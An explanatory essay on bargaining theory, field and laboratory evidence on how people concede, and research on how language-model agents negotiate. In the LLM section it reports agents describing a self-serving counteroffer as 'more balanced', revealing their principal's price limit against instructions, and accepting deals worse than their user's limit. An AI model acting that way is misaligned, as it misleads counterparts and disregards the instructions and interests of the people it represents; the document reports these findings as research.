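The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If the chance was 5 per cent at the start, it grows by 10 per cent an hour, compounded continuously, and reaches certainty after about 30 hours, by which time any rational party has given in. A rational party that is indifferent at the start between waiting and giving in can expect to gain only $16, so two such parties lose $8 between them to delay. If both had demanded $30, each would give in at a rate of only 2.5 per cent an hour, the standoff could last 120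 hours, and each would expect to gain $10.

A stronger reputation for obstinacy shortens the standoff and favours the side that has it. If the seller has a 10 per cent chance of being obstinate and the buyer 5 per cent, the buyer gives in at the start half the time. This raises the seller's average gain to $20, while a rational buyer still expects $16.

Asking for more can weaken a party's position. Suppose each party has a 5 per cent chance of being obstinate at the start, but the buyer demands $30 and the seller $24. The buyer gains a lot if the seller gives in, so even a moderate chance of that keeps the buyer waiting. The seller would get only $10 by giving in and loses little by waiting, so a small chance that the buyer will give in is enough to keep the seller in the talks. By the formula, the seller gives in at 5.7 per cent an hour and the buyer at 3.6 per cent. The seller's continued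 refusal is therefore stronger evidence of obstinacy than the buyer's. To make up for this, the buyer has to give in at the start about two-thirds of the time.

The order of offers matters much less here than in Rubinstein's model. In that model, if the seller could make two offers for every one from the buyer and the rounds were very short, the seller would gain $26.67 instead of $20. A party pretending to be obstinate gains little from an extra turn, because any new offer would end the pretence. Abreu and Gul prove that once the parties have made their opening demands, the result does not depend on the details of the protocol, as long as both can make offers frequently.

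In the limit where the parties can make offers at any moment, the model has only one equilibrium. Abreu and Gul show that the delay disappears as obstinacy becomes very unlikely. If there are many possible obstinate demands, each party's gain is then inversely proportional to how fast it loses value by waiting. A seller who loses 5 per cent an hour would get $26.67 against a buyer who loses 10 per cent.

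In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2008) tested the model in the laboratory by introducing obstinate bargainers. The other participants imitated them, as the theory predicts.

A program with a published concession schedule cannot use this defence, because everyone knows it will concede. It gains nothing by delaying against an opponent who might be obstinate. Keeping the schedule secret protects the program only until its first concession.

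### Refusing unfair offers at random

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a defence that can work even when the opponent knows the agent's exact rule. The agent decides what share would be fair, and accepts a worse offer with a probability just low enough that the opponent gains nothing by making it.

Suppose the buyer considers a gain of $20 each to be fair and the seller demands $25. If the buyer accepted with probability 0.8, the seller would gain 0.8 × $25 = $20 on average, the same as from a fair offer. The buyer therefore accepts with a probability just under 0.8, so the seller does slightly better by asking for $20. In general, the buyer accepts with a probability just below the seller's fair gain divided by the gain the seller demands. That ratio is two-thirds for a demand of $30 and about 51 per cent for $39.

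If the seller makes the demand anyway, the buyer gains $12 on average instead of the $15 from always accepting. The buyer gives up that $3 to make the demand unprofitable for the seller. The buyer still does much better than by refusing every unfair offer, which would leave both with nothing.

The advantage of a partial refusal is clearest when two honest agents disagree about what is fair. Suppose the seller makes the offer and asks for what the seller considers fair, while the buyer thinks the seller deserves less:

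| Seller thinks the seller should gain | Buyer thinks the seller should gain | Chance of a deal | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20.50 | $19.50 | 95% | $19.50 | $18.55 | $1.95 |
| $21 | $19 | 90% | $19.00 | $17.19 | $3.81 |
| $22 | $18 | 82% | $18.00 | $14.73 | $7.27 |
| $25 | $15 | 60% | $15.00 | $9.00 | $16.00 |
| $30 | $10 | 33% | $10.00 | $3.33 | $26.67 |

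These chances are upper limits, because the buyer accepts slightly less often. The share of the deal's value that is lost grows with the disagreement, from a little when it is small to most of the value when it is large. On average, the seller never gains more than the amount the buyer considers fair, so a seller who cared only about money would ask for that amount and lose nothing. A seller who insists on a different idea of fairness gains nothing by it and makes the buyer worse off.

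The rule works only if a refusal is final. If the talks continue, the seller can repeat the demand until the buyer happens to accept. With an 80 per cent chance of acceptance each time, the seller has a 96 per cent chance of succeeding within two attempts. The buyer must also keep to the refusal, even though changing their mind would bring a guaranteed $15. A program can do this more easily than a person, but its opponent has to know that it will follow the rule. Otherwise, its refusals cost money without deterring anyone.

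The buyer also has to know how much the seller gains at each price. A seller who convinces the buyer that his limit is $50 can ask for $65, which looks like an even split of $30. The buyer will accept every time, and the seller will actually gain $25. Random refusal therefore protects against openly greedy demands but not against a lie like Bob's.

### Changing the rules instead

All these defences leave the agent to protect itself within a protocol that rewards stalling. Mohammad would rather change the protocol, and compares this to designing an auction. In a second-price auction, unlike most traditional auctions, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so bidders have no reason to hide what an item is worth to them.

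Mohammad also sees a problem with alternating offers. Any offer may immediately become the agreement, which discourages agents from exploring the possible deals. Letting the agent who made the accepted offer veto it at the last moment would help, but Mohammad does not think it would solve the problem.

Mohammad's alternative is a protocol called Tentative Agreements Unique Offers (TAU). It has two main rules:

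- An agent may repeat an offer, but it must then keep repeating that offer for the rest of the talks.
- The parties agree on a deal only when each of them has both proposed it and accepted it.

The recommended strategy is Wasting Accepting Rational (WAR). The agent first proposes every deal that is worse for it than no deal, in random order. It then proposes the remaining deals from best to worst, and repeats the last one if it runs out. It accepts any proposal that is at least as good as no deal.

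The first stage resembles the filler offers that defeat MiCRO, but here it stops either side from gaining by padding the list with impossible prices. Suppose again that the marketplace allows every whole dollar from $20 to $80, a list on which two MiCRO agents would agree on $50. Under WAR, the seller spends the first 20 rounds proposing the prices it could never accept, from $20 to $39. These prices cannot become the agreement because the seller refuses them when the buyer proposes them. Meanwhile, the buyer rises from $20 to $39. The seller then starts at $80 and the buyer continues from $40, and they meet at $60 in round 41.

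Mohammad states that WAR is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium of TAU, meaning that at every point it is an agent's best choice given its beliefs about the other. The result applies to two agents that know nothing about each other's preferences and have a finite set of possible deals, provided that no other deal is worth exactly as much as the final agreement to only one agent. Under these conditions, according to Mohammad, the agents always find a deal if one exists, and it is Pareto optimal and fair in terms of the agents' rankings. Mohammad also reports that using WAR with TAU was fairer and faster in practice than leading strategies for alternating offers, but revealed more about the agents' preferences.

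Under TAU, a repeated offer becomes an ultimatum, so a buyer who repeats $50 can't raise the offer later, even if the seller turns out to need $55. The ultimatum sometimes works, because a WAR seller with a limit of $40 would still come down to $50. But suppose the buyer's limit is $80, possible prices run from $40 to $80, and the buyer thinks the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The buyer's best ultimatum is then $60, which gains $10 on average. Following WAR also gains $10 on average, so the buyer has no reason to stop conceding early.

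Lying about the limit is more profitable. The same buyer could treat every price above about $67 as unacceptable, proposing those prices first and refusing them when the seller proposes them. An honest WAR seller would then agree to a price halfway between the seller's limit and $67. The buyer would miss a third of the possible deals but gain about $13.33 on average instead of $10. Mohammad's result doesn't cover this buyer, who has a rough idea of the seller's limit. Real buyers and sellers usually have a rough idea of each other's limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no protocol can find every worthwhile deal and still keep such parties honest.

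## How do people concede, and what does it earn them?

People who haggle on eBay use nearly the same protocol as Rubinstein's bargainers, and eBay records every offer. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) analysed listings on the American site from mid-2012 to mid-2013 whose sellers had turned on the "Best Offer" feature, which lets a buyer offer less than the listed price. The seller can accept, decline or counter, and each side can make up to three offers, not counting the listed price. The data cover 88.4 million listings priced at up to $1,000 and about 25 million exchanges in which a buyer made an offer.

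These exchanges contain 1.66 offers on average, and 45 per cent end in a deal. The average first offer is 61 per cent of the listed price, and the average bargained price is 73 per cent. Sellers accept a third of first offers, counter 27 per cent and decline 40 per cent. After a counteroffer, 17 per cent of buyers accept, 25 per cent make another offer and 58 per cent drop out.

Haggling is rarer over cheap goods. When the listed price is under $50, buyers are more likely to pay it without making an offer, and sellers are more likely to accept the offers they get. In *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, Backus and Tadelis (2020) take this as a sign that haggling has a fixed cost, so people do it only when enough money is at stake. They warn that laboratory experiments, which usually have low stakes, may therefore be a poor guide to larger negotiations.

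### How the offers move

Backus and colleagues found that when an eBay exchange continues, the two sides approach each other at a steady pace on average. In the longest exchanges that ended with the buyer accepting, the seller came down by an average of $10.87 per offer and the buyer went up by $12.83. The final price was where lines drawn through each side's earlier offers would have crossed. The average bargainer thus behaves much like an agent that concedes at a constant rate, although some people may concede early and others late.

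The next table compares exchanges in which the buyer made an offer, the seller replied, the buyer raised the offer and the seller then decided. A refusal counts as a concession of zero.

| | Seller accepted | Seller declined |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | About $120 | About $200 |
| Seller's concession | $13.37 | $5.64 |
| Buyer's concession | $11.58 | $14.31 |

In the eBay data, sellers who had barely lowered their price were likely to end up refusing, even when the buyer had conceded more than usual. The small concessions may not have caused the refusals, because a seller whose limit is close to the listed price will concede little and also refuse most offers. The data do not include anyone's limit, so they can't rule out this explanation.

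Backus and Tadelis also report "reciprocal gradualism", meaning that when one side makes a larger concession, the other tends to do so too. Here again the bargainers chose their own pace, so they may not have been responding to each other. Both might move quickly because the item will soon be out of season, for example.

### Splitting the difference

About 7 per cent of offers are halfway between the last two offers, to the nearest percentage point. A buyer's most common first offer is half the listed price, and a seller's most common first counteroffer is the midpoint between the listed price and the buyer's offer. Backus and colleagues estimate that splitting the difference raises the chance of acceptance by 5 to 10 percentage points, enough that a midpoint offer is more likely to be accepted than a slightly more generous one. If the desk is listed at $80 and the buyer offers $48, a counteroffer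 of $64 may be more likely to be accepted than one of $62.

The midpoint is not necessarily fair, since it depends on two numbers that the bargainers chose. If the seller had listed the desk at $96, splitting the difference would have meant a price of $72. Backus and Tadelis point out that anyone who expects the other side to split the difference has a reason to open with an extreme offer. The habit extends beyond eBay. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, found it in seven very different settings, including used-car sales, insurance claims, rickshaw rides and a television game show.

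People may concede in small steps partly because they expect the other side to propose the midpoint between the two offers. Every concession moves that midpoint against the person making it, which puts them in much the same position as a bargainer who may face Compte and Jehiel's arbitrator.

### Which models fit

Rubinstein's model predicts immediate agreement, which describes a third of the exchanges. More than half fail, which private information can explain but the model cannot. Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate that for the median product, 43 per cent of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that some such failures are unavoidable. Sellers' falling asks and buyers' rising offers also fit the screening models, in which the buyers who value the item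 most settle first.

Patient buyers seem to get lower prices, as Rubinstein's model predicts. Backus and colleagues treated buyers as patient if they later chose the slowest delivery option. For used goods, these buyers paid less than others, by 6 to 7 per cent of the item's usual price. For new goods, there was no significant difference. But slow delivery is usually cheaper, so these buyers may have paid less because they were thrifty and refused higher prices, not because they were patient.

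None of the models predicts the preference for midpoints. The published version of *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (2020) says that existing models also cannot explain reciprocal, gradual concessions or talks that fail after several offers. But Backus and Tadelis later wrote that models with private information can account for such failures.

### Concessions that shrink

Tey, Schaerer and colleagues ran experiments that set the pace of one side's concessions to see how the other side would respond. Their paper, *The Impact of Concession Patterns on Negotiations* (2021), reports seven studies with 2,311 participants. They expected that if a negotiator's concessions shrank each time, the other side would think the negotiator was near their limit and ask for less.

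In *Negotiators Should Decrease Concessions Across Rounds* (INSEAD Knowledge), researchers describe several of their studies. In one, MBA students bargained over the rent of a flat with a bot playing the landlord. The advertised rent was $1,500. For some students the bot came down in equal steps, to $1,400, $1,300 and then $1,200. For others it came down in shrinking steps, to $1,300, $1,225 and then $1,200. The students then replied to the $1,200 with a last offer, which averaged $811 after equal steps and $879, or 8 per cent more, after shrinking steps.

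A student who extends each pattern would expect the rent to fall further after equal cuts than after shrinking ones. After three cuts of $100, the next price should be $1,100. The shrinking cuts were $200, $75 and $25, each roughly a third of the one before. If that pattern continued forever, the rent would fall by only about another $12.50. The shrinking cuts help the landlord because they suggest a limit that may not be the real one.

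Another study varied how quickly the concessions shrank. The seller, again a bot, was asking $1,500 for a second-hand laptop.

| Seller's three concessions | Buyers' average last offer |
|---|---|
| Equal | $909 |
| Shrinking slowly | $957 |
| Shrinking at a moderate rate | $975 |
| One very large, then very small | $937 |

The researchers suggest that a very large first concession makes the original price look like a fluke and the later concessions look manipulative.

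In a third study, executive MBA students negotiated a signing bonus by email. Some recruiters raised an offer of $20,000 by $2,000, then $750, then $250, while others raised it to $23,000 in one step. Candidates asked for $23,650 on average after the shrinking concessions and $28,161 after the single one. This was the largest difference among the three studies, but the recruiters also differed in how many concessions they made, so the shrinking steps may explain only part of it.

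Few people make shrinking concessions without prompting. When Tey and colleagues asked 150 experienced professionals to plan a seller's offers over four rounds, 40 per cent chose equal cuts, much like the average eBay bargainer, and only 6 per cent chose shrinking ones. Negotiators can easily use shrinking cuts to signal a false limit, so the tactic might stop working if it became common. The researchers also found that people could protect themselves against it by thinking of a target before the negotiation.

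Shrinking steps put the largest concessions first, a drawback that these comparisons leave out. A tenant who was willing to pay $1,400 and took the first acceptable price would have paid the landlord $1,400 under equal steps but only $1,300 under shrinking ones. The experiments show that shrinking steps work well for reaching a given final price when the other side will not settle earlier. Most of the evidence also concerns the recipient's next offer, and the researchers report worse final deals for recipients in only one of the seven studies.

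### What toughness earns

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of bargaining over a fixed amount. Hard bargainers, who demand a lot and concede little, got better economic results. Soft bargainers did better on measures such as satisfaction and the relationship between the parties. Toughness improved economic results most when the parties could see each other, when the opponent was male, when the experimenters had told participants to maximise their own gain, and when the hard bargainers knew the range of possible deals. Soft bargainers earned most when they accurately matched the other side's concessions. Soft bargaining did not outperform hard bargaining when failure was likely and expensive, although the researchers had expected it to.

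These averages may overstate the benefits of toughness. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, note that many negotiation studies leave out failed talks or encourage participants to agree. They designed an experiment in which failure was an ordinary outcome. In an online chat, each of 173 participants tried to buy a factory from a seller secretly played by the experimenter. The buyer could build a new factory for €30 million, and the seller had another offer of €12 million. The talks began with an offer of €11 million and an asking price of €31 million, and lasted up to six rounds. In each round, the seller either matched the buyer's concession in full or conceded a quarter as much.

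| Seller's response to each concession | Talks that failed |
|---|---|
| Matched in full throughout | 14.0% |
| A quarter for three rounds, then in full | 32.6% |
| In full for three rounds, then a quarter | 30.2% |
| A quarter throughout | 68.2% |

The seller who always gave back a quarter of the buyer's concession closed 32 per cent of the deals, compared with 86 per cent for the one who always matched it. To earn as much on average, the tough seller would have to gain 2.7 times as much from each sale. If matching leads to a price of about €21 million, the midpoint, the seller gains €9 million. The tough seller would then need to gain more than €24 million per sale, but the two sides have only €18 million to divide. A seller who was tough for only half the rounds would earn more on average than one who always matched if this raised the price above about €23 million.

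Some buyers had good reason to refuse. If a buyer came up by less than €4 million in total, a seller who conceded a quarter as much was still asking more than €30 million at the end. Mertes and colleagues conclude that talks failed because the buyer was offered too little, and that the breach of reciprocity itself had no clear effect. Buyers' anger faded when the seller became more generous halfway through and grew when the seller became less generous, but talks failed at almost the same rate in both cases.

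The participants received €15 whatever happened, so refusing an insulting offer cost them nothing. People with real money at stake might have refused less often, and the tough seller would then have done better.

Ambitious first offers involve the same trade-off between a better deal and a higher risk of no deal. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, found a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the agreement, but ambitious offers also led to more anger and more failed talks. *Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025) found that in successful eBay negotiations, when a buyer's first offer was lower by 10 per cent of the listed price, the final price was lower by about 8 per cent of the listed price. Unless the offer came soon after the listing, the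 risk of failure stayed low for first offers of at least 85 per cent of the listed price and rose for lower ones.

Teichmann and colleagues then asked 213 people to imagine selling a bicycle listed at $160. Those who received an offer of $80 expected a final price of $116 on average, compared with $136 for those who received $120. Offering $40 less lowered the expected price by about $19, but it also raised the expected chance of failure from 34 to 59 per cent. Waiting also lowered the expected price, from $130 when the offer came after ten minutes to $123 when it came after two and a half weeks. Nineteen participants accepted the buyer's offer immediately, 14 after a late offer and five after an early one. For the rest, the final price is only a prediction, because the experiment ended before any further bargaining.

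Backus and Tadelis report that eBay sellers who list at a multiple of 100 receive first offers 8 to 12 percentage points lower than sellers who list at a nearby precise price, but are 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They interpret the round number as a signal that the seller will take less for a quicker sale.

### Time pressure

Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne (1998) combined earlier studies in *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* and found that high time pressure led to more concessions, cooperation and agreements. The effect on negotiators' strategies was stronger when the deadline was near and when the negotiation was simple.

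Time pressure had a weaker effect when the opponent was inflexible, so a seller who holds firm and waits for a hurried buyer to give way can expect a smaller effect than average. Time pressure also affected cooperation less when participants had an incentive to perform well, which suggests that unpaid experiments may exaggerate how much people concede in a hurry.

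## How do language models concede when they bargain?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It has no built-in ranking of deals or formula for lowering its demands. A developer's prompt describes the item, the limit and the goal, and the model writes messages that combine a price with reasons for accepting it. Unless the developer adds an explicit rule, the model's concession schedule is the pattern its offers happen to follow.

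A seller bargaining in text can invent a rival buyer, reveal a limit or present a demand as a favour, which ANAC's agents can't do. In a trade of two goods in *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced", although the offer raised the model's share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent objected, and they agreed on a more even trade.

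Text also makes offers harder to identify. If a seller writes that similar desks go for $70, it isn't clear whether the buyer can accept that price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each model separate commands for making an offer, replying to one, sending a message and leaving the talks. Only an offer made with the offer command can become a deal.

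Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested how much such structure helps. They used Agent2Agent, Google's standard for messages between agents with different owners, which governs how messages travel but not whether the resulting deals are good. In free conversation, one model reached a deal in 29 of 30 trials and another in 28. With a fixed format for offers, both reached a deal in every trial, but gains of one and two deals are weak evidence that the format helps. Adding software that checked each message against the rules before delivery made both models' results less variable.

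The same study included an auction in which bidding an item's true value is the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other bid close to the true value but matched it only once. A protocol that rewards honesty therefore doesn't ensure that a model will be honest.

### Small models selling a house

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared language models with people in the sale of a house listed at $240,000. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. For each of four small OpenAI models, the researchers ran 100 negotiations in which the same model played both sides. They described each side's offers with an S-shaped curve:

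offer at turn *x* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

The tanh function goes from −1 to 1, changing slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The anchor, *d*, is the middle of the party's range of offers, and 2*b* is the width of that range. The size of *a* determines how fast the offers move, and *c* helps determine when. Unlike the usual time-based formula, this curve can describe a party that holds firm, gives way and then holds firm again.

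The researchers derived two measures from the curve:

- **Burstiness** is the peak speed of concession. It is the size of *a* multiplied by *b*, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations.
- **The concession-rigidity index** is the share of the talks that falls outside the fast middle stretch, which lasts about 1.32/|*a*| turns. In talks of *T* turns, the index is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*).

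Human sellers had an index of 0.72 in talks that averaged 5.6 turns, so their fast stretch lasted only about 1.6 turns. GPT-4.1-mini had an index of 0.008 as a buyer, so it raised its offers fairly steadily throughout. The table gives the results for negotiations in ordinary language.

| Bargainer | Median price | Buyer's anchor | Seller's anchor | Burstiness (buyer, seller) | Rigidity (buyer, seller) |
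|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | $229,500 | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | $227,500 | 0.29, 0.49 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | $226,500 | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.11, 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 | 0.27, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 | 0.18, 0.47 | 0.008, 0.58 |

Shah and colleagues also describe the anchor as an opening offer, but the human figures can't be opening offers. If they were, buyers would have started above sellers. The prices are stronger evidence than the timing measures, because a curve with four adjustable parameters can fit almost any behavior over five or six turns.

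People settled at the midpoint, while two of the models gave the buyer the entire $10,000 gain. As buyers, all four models made offers centred exactly on the seller's limit. As sellers, three of them often revealed that limit early, against their instructions, which gave the buyer little reason to offer more. Even when the parties could exchange only numbers, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sold for $225,000.

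The models also failed to use their bargaining power. Shah and colleagues varied each side's outside offers and time pressure. In a version that also gave the models details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano sold it for a median of $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. o4-mini sold it for less from a strong position ($226,300) than from a weak one ($235,000).

Tests of larger models contradict Shah and colleagues' conclusion that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. Their study covered only four small models from 2024 and 2025, which is too narrow a sample to support such a broad claim.

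### High openings that still close deals

*PieArena* (2026) compared models with people on cases from business-school negotiation courses, using 167 human sessions at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents. It found that the strongest models performed at the level of MBA students.

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five models from 2025: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3. Each played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with up to ten rounds per negotiation. All 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products. For 200 of these, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so the right result was no deal. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) appears to cover the same study. That December report describes the models as "leading", but newer ones had replaced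 them by then.

The researchers measured a seller's concession rate as the share of its remaining gain that it gave up in each round. If the desk's seller stands to gain $36 at a price of $76 and drops to $70, the rate is 6/36, or 17 per cent.

As a seller, the best model opened far above its limit and came down over several rounds. It earned the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals, whereas people who bargain hard often lose deals. A cautious model that conceded a lot did worst as a buyer on both measures.

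Bergemann and colleagues explain the success of high openings as a form of screening. Buyers who concede quickly reveal a willingness to pay, so they pay more and lose most of the gain. The better models took a similar share of the gain on cheap and expensive items. The weaker models did well only on expensive items, where the two sides' limits were far enough apart to make up for poor strategy.

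The prompt told every model to open aggressively and to make smaller concessions as the talks went on, so the tournament tested how well models carried out this advice, not what they would do without it. Five models are also too few to separate the effect of high openings from that of general ability, since the model that opened highest may have been better at judging when to stop.

### The effect of the last word

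Newer models respond strongly to the rules of the negotiation and the information they have. Erdogan and colleagues had ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, bargain over a price with copies of themselves. The talks lasted two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. Each model played 30 negotiations per condition, and the seller started half of them.

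The researchers scored each deal by its Nash product, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and a deal that leaves one party with nothing scores 0. For the desk, a price of $60 would score 1, $70 would score 0.75 and $78 would score 0.19.

With two messages, the party that starts makes the only offer. If both limits are known, game theory predicts that this party will take almost everything. GPT-6 Sol came close to this, and its deals had an average score of 0.06. With six messages, the party that starts still makes the last offer, so the prediction is the same. But GPT-6 Sol's deals then averaged 0.83 and Claude Opus 5.5's averaged 0.92, which means that both models shared the gain much more evenly than the theory predicts.

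Grok 4.7 stayed closer to the theory. With six messages and known limits, its sellers got 98.7 per cent of the gain when they started and 17.4 per cent when the buyer started. A marketplace designer might not want the split to depend so much on who goes first.

The result depended on what Grok 4.7 knew. When each agent knew only its own limit and that a deal was possible, 80 per cent of the six-message negotiations succeeded, and the deals averaged 0.89. When each agent knew both limits, every negotiation succeeded, but the deals were more one-sided, and the average fell to 0.17.

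GPT-5.1 often raised its demand at the end of a negotiation. When both limits were known, it made an offer in the fifth message, the last that could contain one, in 17 of 30 negotiations. In 13 of those 17, it demanded more than in its previous offer, which the monotonic concession protocol would forbid.

With two goods to trade, detailed knowledge of the other side's preferences can reduce the total gain. Erdogan and colleagues counted "extractive" counteroffers, which increase the proposer's gain but reduce the other side's by more. In markets that gave the second agent the most room for such offers, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 of them per negotiation when it knew only which good the other side preferred, and 1.50 when it knew the exact values. Across all the two-good markets, knowing the exact values reduced its total gains from 97.7 to 90.8 per cent of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 5's rose from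 72.1 to 85.6 per cent because its proposals improved. Good trades are harder to find with ten goods, and knowing the exact values helped nine of the ten models.

None of this resembles the small models' fixed prices. But Shah and colleagues varied outside offers and time pressure, while Erdogan and colleagues varied information and the number of messages, so the newer models may still make poor use of an outside offer.

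### Giving ground for nothing

Frontier models, like small ones, can reveal their limits. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an office market run by AI agents, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5, a frontier model at the time, advertised for a bicycle and announced that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent, also using Opus 4.5, asked $75 for an old folding bike in need of repair. The buyer offered $55, the seller suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. This single case doesn't show how often such models disclose a budget.

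A model can also concede when it doesn't need to. In the study by Shah and colleagues, o4-mini, playing the buyer, conceded fastest when it had a strong outside offer and little time pressure.

More capable models concede less within the same family, but this does not hold between families. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts that set a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer had private information about demand. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent of the gain and the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent. But when flagship models from different companies negotiated, Alibaba's Qwen kept 27 per cent as a seller and Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent. When both sides used models from the same family, buyers averaged 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

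The conversation itself accounts for part of these differences. When Liang and Xu restricted the agents to numerical offers, the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's negotiations rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. Google's mid-tier and flagship models shifted towards sellers instead, so removing the text doesn't reliably help either side.

Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that training models on human ratings may explain some premature concessions. Raters tend to favour agreeable answers, and an agreeable negotiator may accept the other side's view of a fair price.

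Further training can change how readily a model concedes. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gain but reduced the number of deals. A second stage, which rewarded the models for their results against a fixed opponent, brought back the deals but lost some of the extra gain. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing deal.

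### Needless delay

In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, the models took more than twice as many rounds as in the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium. They reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of 9,840 negotiations, and their contracts were worth 95.4 per cent of the largest possible joint gain before discounting for delay. Delay then reduced the gain by between 21 and 34 per cent of that maximum, depending on how patient the parties were. Liang and Xu treat this loss as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms would lose, because discounting means something different when programs bargain.

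| Model tier | Average rounds | Joint gain before the cost of delay | Contracts that lost money for one party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The more capable flagship models negotiated for longer and went through more proposals, but they also found better contracts, so some of their delay was useful. By a rough calculation from these averages, the extra half-round is worthwhile if a deal keeps at least about 85 per cent of its value each round. If it keeps less, the weaker models' quick contracts are worth more overall, even though some of them lose money for one side.

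### Deals worse than no deal

Of these failures, accepting a losing deal most clearly becomes rarer as models become more capable. In Liang and Xu's study, even the middle tier of models accepted one in only 0.6 per cent of negotiations.

In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, every model accepted prices that would leave it with a loss less than 1 per cent of the time when a good deal was possible. When no good deal was possible, the rate for sellers ranged from zero for o3 to 2.3 per cent for GPT-4.1, and no buyer's rate was above 0.4 per cent. The prompt told the models to calculate their gain before each decision, which probably helped them avoid losses.

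Newer models still have this problem. In the price negotiations run by Erdogan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a losing offer in 8.9 per cent of negotiations when it had no information about the other side's limit, 5.6 per cent when it was told that a good deal was possible, and none when it was given both limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone although its user hoped to spend $500. Ordinary software can catch such errors by comparing each price with the limit before the agent accepts. Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for weaker models.

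A high deal rate is weak evidence that an agent bargains well, because losing deals count too. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, which tests how well agents bargain beyond whether they reach a deal. Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations against a simulated opponent with a hidden limit, degree of urgency and bargaining stance. The researchers wrote the opponent's rules, so they could calculate the best strategy against it.

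The evaluation measured how often a model agreed when a deal was possible and its share of the gain when it did. Multiplying the two gives the model's average share across all possible deals. A model that closes 98 per cent of possible deals for 40 per cent of the gain averages 39 per cent, while one that closes 85 per cent for 60 per cent of the gain averages 51 per cent. Other measures covered agreements when no good deal existed, errors in guessing the opponent's hidden traits, and broken rules. The strongest models reached nearly all the possible deals, but they differed in how much they earned, how accurately they guessed the opponent's traits and how reliably they followed the rules.

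TERMS-Bench can also help find the cause of a poor result. The researchers first give the model the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits, then the traits themselves. If a model selling the desk earns more with the correct probabilities, it had been inferring the wrong ones from the buyer's offers. If it still sells too cheaply after being told that the buyer will pay $80, it is failing to use that information.

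### The model and its instructions

A person who delegates bargaining can choose the model and tell it how to behave. Anthropic compared the effects of these two choices in Project Deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what bargaining style. Their agents then traded for a week without human involvement and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran four parallel versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

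On average, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. Much of the advantage could come from the opening price. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Haiku also sold a folding bike for $38 to the same buyer who paid Opus $65 for it.

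The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point fairness scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers earned about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude to ask for about $26 more, and the higher asking prices explained almost all of the difference. The market was small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

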